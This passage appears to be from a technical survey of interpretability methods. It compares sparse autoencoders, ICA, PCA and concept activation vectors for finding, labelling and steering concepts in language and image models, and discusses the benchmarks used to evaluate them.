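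Limiting the number of components makes this a test of separation. A linear probe that can use every component can undo any invertible mixing $M$, so apart from the effects of regularisation, it predicts equally well from $e$ and from $Me$, even if $M$ is random. In the earlier two-factor example, either PCA component alone predicts $z_1$ correctly 75% of the time. Predicting it perfectly takes both PCA components but only one ICA component.

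As with the scores for image models, a component that follows a real but unfamiliar factor will do badly on either test.

### Automated labels

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used automated labels to compare SAEs with PCA, ICA, random directions and the network's own coordinates. They worked mainly on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and studied its residual stream, a vector of 512 numbers that each layer adds to and passes on. Their SAEs had twice as many components as the residual stream has dimensions.

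Each component's activation was recorded on every token of 50,000 text fragments. GPT-4 wrote a description of the component from five of the fragments that activated it most strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activation on each token of ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The component's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Even SAE components often scored low. Among the first five in layer 1, a component for the letter W scored 0.55, one for legal terms 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11.

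Averaged over 150 components per method, SAE scores were far above those of all the alternatives in the early layers. The SAEs' lead shrank with depth. ICA, the best of the alternatives, was comparable in layer 4, and the SAEs were barely ahead in the final layer. The network's own coordinates were no easier to interpret than random directions.

PCA and ICA components might be harder to describe than SAE components because they have non-zero values on almost all tokens, while SAE components are active on few. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues kept only the largest PCA and ICA values for each token, as many as the SAE had active components. This narrowed the gap in scores only slightly. The SAEs also scored higher when GPT-3.5 made its predictions only on random fragments, although scores fell. Their higher scores did not depend on an overcomplete dictionary, since SAEs with fewer components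 than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones.

"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" also tested how many components must be changed to alter a specific behaviour in Pythia-410M. Given a story in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice hands over a snack, the model should predict that Bob receives it. The experiment ran the model on the same story with Vanessa in place of Bob, then copied component scores from that run into the run on the original story. Bringing the predictions equally close to those for the Vanessa story took fewer and smaller changes with sparse autoencoder components than with PCA components. An autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage. The experiment did not include ICA.

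SAEs also describe activations more accurately than PCA for the same number of coefficients. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the two with 64 coefficients per token, setting aside the first principal component. Fixed PCA always uses the next 64 components, while adaptive PCA uses the 64 components with the largest scores for each token. The table shows the share of variance each method leaves unexplained.

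| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |

This is weak evidence that the SAE's components are the right ones, because SAE training directly minimises this error and feature absorption can occur without changing it. The remaining error also worsens the model's predictions. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity (roughly, the effective number of candidates for the next token) rose from 25 to 40. PCA and ICA reconstruct the activations exactly if they keep one component per dimension.

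### Getting ICA to converge

Liu and Han argue that researchers have underestimated ICA because standard programs work poorly on language-model activations. They point out that the 2023 comparison used FastICA from scikit-learn, a general-purpose library. A few tokens have activation vectors far longer than the rest, which can distort the whitening. A few components also keep changing long after the others have settled. FastICA's usual stopping rule depends on the component that is changing most, so these few can make an entire layer count as a failure.

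Liu and Han fitted components to a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, after dividing each activation by its length. If a layer failed the strict rule, they still accepted it if 95% of its components had settled, and marked the remaining components as unstable. If it failed this rule too, they halved the number of components and tried again. The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers they accepted with the full number of components.

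| Activations | Strict rule | Softer rule if the strict one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2 | 6 |
| Divided by length | 8 | 10 |

Some of the increase from 2 to 10 comes from relaxing the definition of success. Normalisation alone raises the number to 8, but this benefit depends on the sample. With 100,000 activations per layer, seven layers passed the strict rule and nine passed the softer one, with or without normalisation.

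Convergence does not show that the components are correct, either. With only 1,000 normalised activations, nine layers passed the strict rule, although 1,000 points in 768 dimensions can hardly determine 768 directions. Normalisation also departs from the linear model, because it divides all the scores in an activation by the same number. This makes even independent factors somewhat dependent and discards any information in the activation's length.

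In all three models, the fitted ICA components had the highest excess kurtosis, followed by the directions of public SAEs and then random directions. ICA is designed to find non-Gaussian directions, so its higher kurtosis mainly confirms that the fit worked. The difference between SAE and random directions is more informative, because SAE training does not optimize for non-Gaussianity. It suggests that ICA and SAEs find partly similar structure.

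### Human labels for ICA components

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) found interpretable ICA components in word embeddings, and Musil and Mareček (2024) tested such components with an automated version of the odd-word-out task described earlier. Liu and Han later found similar structure in the embeddings of their three models. In Qwen's embeddings, "king" and "queen" share a component for royalty, and "queen" also has components for women and for the letter Q.

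The main test used 50 converged components per model, drawn at random from the embeddings and all later layers. An expert annotator studied the text on which a component was strongest and proposed a label. The annotator then wrote prompts that should activate the component and similar ones that should not. For example, the annotator labeled a component in layer 10 of GPT-2 "gaming language". It scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon in a video game and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about when to leave before dinner.

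Of the 150 components, 127 received a high-confidence label, 8 a medium-confidence label and 7 a low-confidence label, while 8 remained unclear. A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts and judged 121 of them supported and 6 partly supported. The expert often made the labels more precise, for instance by narrowing "Scientific research, citation" to the full stop after a title in a reference list.

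These results show that people can describe most ICA components, but not that ICA is better than other methods. Nobody labelled SAE components, PCA components or random directions under the same protocol, so there is no baseline for the figure of 127. The second expert also saw the original label before testing it, which makes agreement more likely. Many of the patterns are also simple, with about two thirds of the components responding to a single word, a short phrase or a surface feature such as an initial letter.

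Other components depend on context. Liu and Han examined a paragraph that used the word "bank" twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. All four occurrences had the same components in the embedding layer, but in later layers they had different mixtures of components for finance, water, buildings and posture. The last occurrence refers to the river but activated components for finance, which is reasonable because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and the words that make the meaning clear come after "bank".

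Liu and Han measured this dependence on context by giving the model only the last token of an example, then the last two, and so on up to 11. They recorded how many tokens were needed before the component was again among the 15 strongest, with its original sign. Components with higher excess kurtosis needed fewer tokens, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models.

This may explain why Cunningham and colleagues found that automated scores rose slightly with kurtosis. A component that responds to one word is easier to describe from a few examples than one that depends on something ten words earlier. Labelling therefore probably favours local components, even if the others matter just as much in the model.

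### Predicting concepts from a few components

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects eight measures of SAE quality, including sparse probing. The probing tasks include identifying the profession of a biography's subject, the language of a document and the topic of a news article. For each task, the benchmark averages every component's activation over a text and selects the $k$ components whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. A logistic regression then predicts the label from those components alone.

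In Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs' advantage over the PCA baseline grew substantially as $k$ rose from 1 to 5. If the advantage came from giving each concept a single component, one would expect it to shrink. Feature splitting is a plausible explanation, because when an SAE divides a concept among several components, several of them are needed to recover it.

Liu and Han ran the same test with ICA, on two layers of each of their three models. They treated the positive and negative sides of each component as separate features, because ICA scores can be negative. ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA and ITDA, a sparse-coding method that requires little training. In one layer of Gemma, ICA also beat smaller dictionaries taken from Matryoshka SAEs.

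The result against PCA is the most useful for comparing the classical methods, because both return at most one component per dimension. It agrees with the theory that non-Gaussianity is a better guide than variance to finding separate factors. The result against SAEs is harder to interpret. A larger dictionary gives SAEs more chances of a good match by luck, but it also splits concepts more finely, which counts against them when $k$ is small.

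*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested these measures. Chanin repeated the standard probing test on the same SAE with different random seeds. The scores varied enough that two single measurements must differ by about 0.035 at $k = 1$, or 0.012 at $k = 5$, to be distinguishable. For a newer version of the test with 113 datasets, differences of 0.004 at $k = 1$ and 0.008 at $k = 5$ are enough. Small gaps between ICA and SAEs on the standard test may therefore be noise.

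Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Each SAE had 4,096 components, enough for about the most common quarter of the directions. A good measure should rank the SAEs by how well their directions match the true ones when the task involves directions that fit in the SAE, but its scores should be unrelated to that match when the task involves the rarer ones. The table gives the rank correlations for sparse probing and for targeted probe perturbation (TPP), a test that removes components instead of reading them.

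| Measure | Components used | Common directions | Rare directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing | 4 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP | 100 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Sparse probing does fairly well, but its scores saturate too early with 16 components. In that case, almost every SAE scored above 99% on single directions, even though the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The artificial activations are also exact sums of fixed directions, while real activations may not be.

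### Removing a few components

TPP starts with a separate probe for each of several classes, such as professions. For each class, it sets the most relevant components to zero and compares the loss of accuracy in that class's probe with the loss in the others. The score is high if this lowers the accuracy of the intended probe without affecting the others.

In all three models Liu and Han tested, ICA scored higher than public SAEs when a small or medium number of components were removed. When more were removed, the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook ICA. Liu and Han attribute this to dictionary size. Removing 500 components takes away a large part of an ICA solution for GPT-2 but only a small part of a typical SAE, so with ICA it is more likely to damage unrelated probes.

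However, the early lead may not mean much. In the table, TPP with ten components was unrelated to how well an SAE recovered the common directions, and more closely related to how well it did on tasks about directions it had no room for. Chanin also found that TPP scores with 50 or more components fell as training progressed, for every SAE tested, and recommended against using the measure at all. Liu and Han mention this audit and treat TPP as one piece of evidence among several.

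Some of ICA's lead could also come from TPP's tendency to give dense codes high scores. Karvonen and colleagues found unexpectedly high TPP scores for SAEs with more than 400 active components per token, and ICA components are almost never exactly zero.

### How similar the two sets of directions are

Liu and Han compared the methods directly by looking for the closest public SAE direction to each ICA component. The overlap was moderate in all three models and at all depths. As examples, they gave the labelled components with the lowest, median and highest cosine in each model.

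| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The closest of 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with any given direction. The median cosine is therefore far above chance, but the lowest is not. Most of the components would still fall short of the 0.7 threshold that researchers use to decide whether two SAEs share a component. SAE runs also give different components from one another, so an ICA component without a match isn't necessarily spurious.

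In the examples with the lowest cosines, the nearest SAE component was inactive on the text where the ICA component was strongest, but in the other examples it was active there. For instance, both methods found a component for the word "after" in GPT-2, with a cosine of 0.44 between the two. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, the SAE components mostly peaked on one or two tokens, while some ICA components stayed active across "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

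ICA cannot replace a large dictionary if a layer is in superposition, because it returns at most one component per dimension. Liu and Han recommend it as a first look at a layer, partly because it takes much less compute to fit. Their largest models have about two billion parameters, so it is unclear how well ICA would work on much larger ones.

### A control with an untrained network

A component can be easy to describe even if the model has learned nothing. Following work by Heap and colleagues (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B and on the same layer of a copy with its initial random weights. Automated labels for the SAE components were only slightly more accurate for the trained model. For both models, they were much more accurate than labels for the network's individual coordinates.

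A likely reason is that a random network still gives different tokens different activations, so an SAE can find components for particular words or groups of words, which are easy to label. A high automated score therefore shows that a component follows a pattern in the text, but not that the model learned that pattern in training.

Sparse probing distinguished the two networks much better. SAEs on the trained model clearly outperformed those on the random one, which did about as well as individual coordinates or worse. Some of this difference reflects the information available, since a probe on the whole residual stream was 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one. TPP again gave an odd result, with higher scores for the random model, though Karvonen and colleagues caution that its scores are hard to compare between models.

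Liu and Han did not report this control for ICA. Many of their components respond to single words, so some would probably also appear in an untrained network.

The scoring method also affects results for automated labels. In SAEBench, the judge receives a description and 14 passages, 10 of them random, and picks the ones that activate the component. If none of the random passages does, a judge that picks nothing is right on 71% of the passages. One widely used SAE for Gemma 2 2B scored 84% in Chanin's tests. SAEs scored well above PCA on this measure, but the test may suit PCA poorly because a PCA component has a non-zero score on nearly every passage.

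Automated descriptions can also be wrong about what a component responds to. Liu and Han tested an SAE component in Gemma that a public database described as "positive affirmations and encouragement". Its activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's hobbies, 77 when they changed the subject to a man, and 41 when they also replaced the hobbies with cars, football and video games. The component seems to respond more to conventionally feminine descriptions than to encouragement.

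### Comparison with ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE components help detect concepts in practice, using 113 classification datasets and activations from Gemma 2 9B. SAE probes could use the 16 or 128 most relevant components. The alternatives, including logistic regression, regression on PCA scores and small neural networks, used the original activations.

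They simulated someone who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options changed the choice for 14 of the 113 datasets and slightly lowered the average result. SAE probes also gave no overall benefit when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight datasets where the test data differed from the training data, for example by being translated into another language, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

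This is consistent with the sparse-probing results. An ordinary probe can use any direction in the activation space, whether or not it matches a component, and can use information that the SAE fails to encode. SAEs can therefore isolate concepts better than PCA and still be the wrong tool for someone who has labels and only wants accurate predictions. The same argument applies to ICA, because all its components together contain no more information than the original activations.

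Good labels also don't guarantee that a component is useful for changing a model's behaviour. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a weak rank correlation of 0.30 between automated interpretability and success at steering in 90 SAEs on three language models.

### Why the verdicts on ICA differ

The results of the 2023 and 2026 studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. In the 2023 study, ICA was already the best alternative to SAEs and matched them in layer 4. The 2026 study shows that people can label most ICA components and that these components predict concepts about as well as public SAEs do, but it does not show that they are easier to interpret than SAE components.

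Some of the remaining difference between ICA and the SAEs probably comes from how ICA was fitted. Liu and Han's results on GPT-2 make it plausible that the earlier ICA baseline had not converged properly. However, they did not refit ICA to Pythia-70M and score it again, so nobody knows how much of the SAEs' lead would remain with a properly converged baseline.

The two studies also used different tests. In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 had to predict exact activations from a description that GPT-4 had written from five text fragments. In the 2026 study, experts could examine as many examples as they needed, write their own prompts and revise the label. A component that depends on distant context could easily fail the automated test and still receive a confident human label. In a fair comparison, annotators would label components from a converged ICA, an SAE and PCA, along with random directions,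 all from the same layer, without knowing which method produced each one.

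## Interventions: changing one concept and leaving the others alone

A component that predicts a concept perfectly can still be the wrong one to edit. Suppose one neuron outputs $z + n$ and a second outputs $n$, where $z$ is the concept's score and $n$ is something unrelated. The first neuron minus the second gives $z$, so a probe would learn the direction (1, −1). But changing $z$ alone moves the activation along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to an activation raises $z$ by 2 and also lowers $n$ by 1. Later layers might also not use a component, in which case editing it has no effect on the network's output.

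In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured separately how well SAE components in Gemma 2 2B and 9B detect concepts and how well they control them. For each component, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most when projected onto the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the component's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the component on a neutral prompt and measured how much probability the highest-ranked token on the list gained.

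Few components had both a high input score and a high output score. Those in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third had the reverse. For example, a component in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A component in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A component with a low output score can still affect the output, since the "primary" component changed it, though not towards the tokens on its own list.

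To measure selectivity, one has to track the other concepts too. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, steer with the component for concept $i$ and divide the change in that concept by the total change in the others:

$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_i \log p(z_i)|}{\sum_{j \neq i} |\Delta_i \log p(z_j)|}.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change caused by steering with component $i$, and the probabilities come from probes on the model's last layer. If the target concept changes by 2 and three other concepts change by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the selectivity is 2. Another score, independence, has the same numerator but divides by the changes in concept $i$ caused by steering with the other concepts' components. Targeted probe perturbation, the test on which ICA did well, makes a similar comparison using probe accuracy.

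### Labelled directions for correlated concepts

A CAV taken from a classifier's weights has the same weakness as the probe in the first example. Erogullari and colleagues therefore start from a variant called the Pattern-CAV, which predicts the activations from the label instead of the label from the activations. With labels $t_n$ of 1 or −1, it solves

$$\min_{w,b} \sum_n \|e_n - t_n w - b\|^2.$$

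The solution is half the difference between the average activation with the concept and the average without it. In the first example, this is (1, 0) as long as $n$ is unrelated to the label.

Correlated concepts, such as "beard" and "necktie" in the CelebA photographs of celebrities, are still a problem because the average activation for "beard" includes some of the network's response to neckties. If two concepts have variance 1, correlation $\rho$ and directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, the Pattern-CAV for the first is $d_1 + \rho d_2$. For example, if $\rho$ is 0.5 and the network stores the concepts along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the CAVs are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Their cosine is 0.8, although the true directions are at right angles. In CelebA, the CAVs for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" overlapped heavily, while the CAVs for concepts that rarely occur together, such as "mustache"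 and "makeup", pointed in opposite directions.

To separate them, Erogullari and colleagues fit all the CAVs together and add a penalty on overlap:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAV}} + \alpha\,\|CC^\top - I\|_F^2.$$

The rows of $C$ are the CAVs, scaled to length 1, so $CC^\top$ contains their cosines. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two CAVs with cosine 0.8, the penalty before weighting is $2 \times 0.8^2 = 1.28$. With $\alpha = 0$ the CAVs don't change, and with a very large $\alpha$ they become orthogonal but may no longer match their concepts. Another weight, $\beta$, can strengthen or weaken the penalty for chosen pairs.

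Tests of this method used two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, with 40 labelled attributes in CelebA and the body parts of synthetic birds in a dataset called FunnyBirds. In the bird images, a given beak came with a particular tail in 70% of cases. The CAVs became almost or completely orthogonal within 300 passes through the data, and on average they still distinguished examples with and without each concept nearly as well as before. Discrimination improved most for "pale skin" and declined most for "young". On CelebA, values of $\alpha$ from 0.0001 to 1 gave orthogonal CAVs with slightly better average discrimination than no penalty, while much larger values made discrimination collapse. These figures measure how well one can read a concept by projecting onto its CAV, so they provide little evidence about editing.

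The editing tests used CelebA only. In one, Erogullari and colleagues added the "necktie" CAV to the internal representation of an image generator. The original CAV also added moustaches and glasses, while the orthogonal one added the necktie with much less of either. They showed this on example images and did not count side effects over a whole test set.

In the other, more quantitative test, they stamped a date on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the rest, so that a classifier for blond hair would learn to rely on the stamp. A white box appeared in half of the stamped images and a tenth of the others. Removing the stamp's original CAV from the activations improved accuracy slightly on images that all had the stamp but lowered it considerably on clean ones. When they removed the orthogonal CAV instead, the classifier did well on both. The stamp was correlated with blond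 hair as well as with the box, so the original CAV probably contained part of the hair direction, and removing it made the classifier worse at recognizing blond hair.

### Whether the directions should be orthogonal

The penalty gives the right answer if the CAVs overlap only because the concepts are correlated in the data. It gives the wrong one if the network itself stores them along overlapping directions. The cosines cannot distinguish these cases, as two small examples show:

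| | Correlated concepts, orthogonal storage | Independent concepts, overlapping storage |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.5 | 0 |
| True directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
| CAVs before scaling | (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) | (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
| Nearest orthogonal pair | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Effect of adding the first | $z_1$ rises by 1 | $z_1$ rises by ⅔, $z_2$ falls by ⅓ |

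The CAVs in the two columns are identical once scaled to length 1. Making them orthogonal recovers the true directions in the left column but introduces a side effect in the right column, where the original CAVs had none.

The labels contain enough information to tell the cases apart. Predicting the activations from both labels at once, instead of fitting each CAV separately, would give the true directions in both columns. This requires labels for every concept that correlates with the target, and enough images in which the concepts differ, but it does not assume that the directions are orthogonal. It would be a natural baseline to compare the penalty against.

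Unlike PCA, the penalty allows the scores to correlate, and the labels determine which orthogonal directions it uses. The penalty therefore succeeds in the left column, where PCA would return the sum and difference of the concepts. Both methods fail in the right column.

Some concepts are also logically connected. CelebA has labels for both "goatee" and "no beard", and adding a goatee ought to reduce "no beard", so an edit that left "no beard" unchanged would be a mistake. The penalty makes more sense for "necktie" and "moustache", since a person can have either without the other.

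### Relevance in place of variance

A direction can have a label or a large variance without the network using it. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) adapt PCA and ICA to account for the network's response. For each activation $e$, they compute a context vector $c$ that describes how the output responds to each neuron. In the simplest version, $c$ is the gradient of the output. The relevance of a unit direction $w$ is $(w^\top e)(w^\top c)$.

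Their first method, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the direction with the highest average relevance. This is the leading eigenvector of

$$\mathbb{E}[ec^\top + ce^\top].$$

If $c = e$, PRCA reduces to PCA without subtracting the mean. The two methods differ when, for example, two independent neurons have mean 0 and variances 100 and 1, and the output is the ReLU of the second. PCA ranks the first neuron highest because it varies more. PRCA chooses the second because the output depends only on that neuron.

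Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) extends this to several orthogonal subspaces. It looks for subspaces that are highly relevant to some images, while keeping the total relevance fairly balanced between them. With $c = e$, whitened activations, one-dimensional subspaces and a particular setting of the balance, it becomes ICA by kurtosis. The relevance is then the squared score, and the objective rewards a large average fourth power of the score. This special case only looks for high kurtosis, so it would still return the sum and difference of the ±1 factors that FastICA separated earlier.

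Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA by keeping one direction, using it to rank the patches of an image by relevance, and removing the patches in that order. If the direction captures what the network uses, the score for the correct class should fall quickly, so lower values in the table are better. VGG16 and NFNet-F0 classified ImageNet photographs, and ResNet18 classified scenes.

| Direction | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
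|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant single feature map | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| PCA | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| PRCA | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Whole activation | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |

On NFNet-F0, the leading PCA direction did worse than a random direction. On ResNet18, the gap between PCA and PRCA was well within the error bars.

The DRSA test divided the activation space into four subspaces and removed the image patches most relevant to each, in parallel. On VGG16, DRSA scored 2.81, compared with 3.20 when it used activations instead of the context vector and 4.07 for random subspaces. On NFNet-F0, DRSA and the activation version tied. For the class "basketball", the four subspaces highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Subspaces score better on this test when they respond to different places in the image, so it would not show whether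 a method can separate the ball's colour from its shape. The test also edits the image, not the subspace. PRCA and DRSA find directions that matter to an output. That seems a sensible first step before steering, but these experiments do not show that steering along those directions would be selective.

### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues tested selectivity directly, using sentences in which they controlled voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They used a grammar to generate about 383,000 training sentences, such as one about a brilliant scientist celebrating remarkable findings. They could set how strongly two concepts, such as science and positive sentiment, were correlated. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, along with supervised probes for comparison.

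The probes correlated with the true concepts far more strongly than any SAE did. The best SAEs were SSAEs, a contrastive variant. Most methods, including the probes, started to get worse when the correlation between two concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5.

The SAEs looked better on the DCI measures. Most components followed only one concept, and together they contained nearly all the information about the four concepts. But completeness was low, because each concept was spread over many components. A probe kept improving noticeably until it had at least ten of them. These scores suggest that steering one component should affect only one concept, though perhaps weakly.

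For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues chose the component with the largest estimated effect on a last-layer probe, set it to five times its maximum activation, and measured all the concepts. The table gives the average selectivity for SAEs trained on data with a correlation of 0.1 or 0.9, with the best single value in brackets.

| SAE | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
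|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.25 (1.06) |
| TopK | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.32 (1.01) |
| SSAE | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.25 (0.98) |

Steering raised the intended concept. But a selectivity of 0.30 means the changes in the other concepts, spread over several values, add up to more than three times the change in the target. Correlation in the training data can't be the main cause of the low selectivity, since the scores were about as low at a correlation of 0.1 as at 0.9. The size of the edit may be part of the cause, because five times the maximum takes the activation well outside its normal range, where the probes are also less reliable.

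Mueller and colleagues then steered two components at once and found that the effects on a concept's log-odds added up almost exactly ($R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00). They take this to mean that the components act on separate subspaces even though each affects several concepts. Additivity seems weak evidence for that, because if the rest of the network responds roughly linearly, the effects of any two directions add up, even when the directions overlap heavily. Still, someone who has measured each component's side effects separately can use this result to estimate the effect of a combined edit.

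### A task with known internal variables

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a task in which two people go somewhere, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Other researchers had already mapped how GPT-2 Small does this task. The three attributes that matter are the giver's name, the recipient's name, and which of the two names comes first.

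Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary from average activations. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the overall average. This extends the Pattern-CAV idea to attributes with many values, and it avoids the correlation problem if the attributes vary independently. To change the recipient from John to Mary, they subtracted John's vector from the activation and added Mary's. They counted an edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same next token as it did with the activation from a real prompt where Mary was the recipient.

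For a fair comparison, each SAE edit could remove one component and add one. Ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but TopK SAEs were competitive, as were gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a component is active and how strongly. In addition to accuracy, Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, because an SAE with one component for every combination of names and order could make any edit perfectly by replacing the whole activation, without separating anything.

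These good results came from SAEs trained on activations from the task itself. Ordinary SAEs trained on general web text did worse. The SAEs also did best when the algorithm could choose whichever components brought the activation closest to the one from the target prompt. Choosing components by how well they matched the attribute's label was less successful. The first method shows that the dictionary can express the edit, but a user who wants to change a concept usually has no target activation to copy.

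### Almost orthogonal dictionaries

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) apply the orthogonality idea to a whole SAE dictionary. They prove a bound on an edit's side effects, and this bound grows with the average squared cosine between the dictionary's directions. The proof assumes that the network reads each feature's score by projecting onto that feature's direction, so any overlap between directions causes interference.

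Their SAE had 65,536 components in Gemma 2 2B, whose layers have only 2,304 dimensions, so the components' directions cannot all be orthogonal. In any arrangement, the squared cosines between one direction and all the others add up to at least 27 on average. The bound on interference therefore cannot get close to zero, although actual interference may be much smaller because only 20 components are active at a time.

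Miller and colleagues fine-tuned the SAE with a penalty on overlap, inserted it halfway through the model, and then fine-tuned the language model around it on mathematics problems, so the method is not purely post-hoc. They found 12 components for male first names and swapped one for another in 30 word problems, which gave 3,960 tests. The model used the new name 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest one. Its accuracy on the problems stayed about the same. In one case, they replaced the component for "Mike" with one for aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer.

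The evidence for fewer side effects is weaker. The share of the original text that was kept in the same order after the edit was 76.3% without the penalty and 77.3% with the strongest penalty, but it fell to 74.6% and 73.0% at the two intermediate settings. The penalty seems to have made the intended change more reliable, with at most a small gain in selectivity. Swapping a concept that the solution depends on would be a harder test than swapping a character's name, which doesn't affect the arithmetic.

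### AxBench and the reply

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on a much larger scale, with 500 concepts in one of its main test sets. The model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards a concept. A language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any grade of 0 makes the score 0.

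The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B, including later results from Arad and colleagues, who discarded components with low output scores. LoRA fine-tunes the model through small additions to its weights. LoReFT and ReFT-r1 learn edits to the activations from labelled examples. DiffMean uses the difference between average activations with and without the concept, much like a Pattern-CAV.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
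|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all components | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In the original results, asking the model to include the concept worked best by far, and even DiffMean beat the SAEs. Arad and colleagues attribute the SAEs' weak scores partly to poorly chosen components, and their filter helps. But at layer 31, three quarters of the improvement over the original result was present before any filtering, so that part must come from other differences in procedure. Filtering also removes the concepts whose components fail the test, while the other methods' averages still include them.

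Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, obtained scores close to LoRA's from SAEs on the same model after changing three things. They labelled components with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", instead of with descriptions written by a language model. They dropped rare tags and components with low output scores, then kept only the 50 best matches between component and tag for each forum. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each component, whereas AxBench had used one setting for all.

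Careful selection seems to matter a good deal, since the selected components steered better than random ones even with their old descriptions and without the output-score filter. Removing that filter generally made only a modest difference, which is surprising because Arad and colleagues emphasized it. Very sparse SAEs were no better than denser ones, although Wang and colleagues' study of 90 SAEs had found that the link between interpretability and steering was strongest in sparse ones.

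The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest, because the papers test different things. AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well an SAE can steer towards it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with an SAE and look for components that steer towards any concept they can name. Their concepts also seem to be easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. The LoRA score was measured on AxBench's concepts, and LoRA might well have scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's. Prompting still scored higher than the SAEs, and their approach did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

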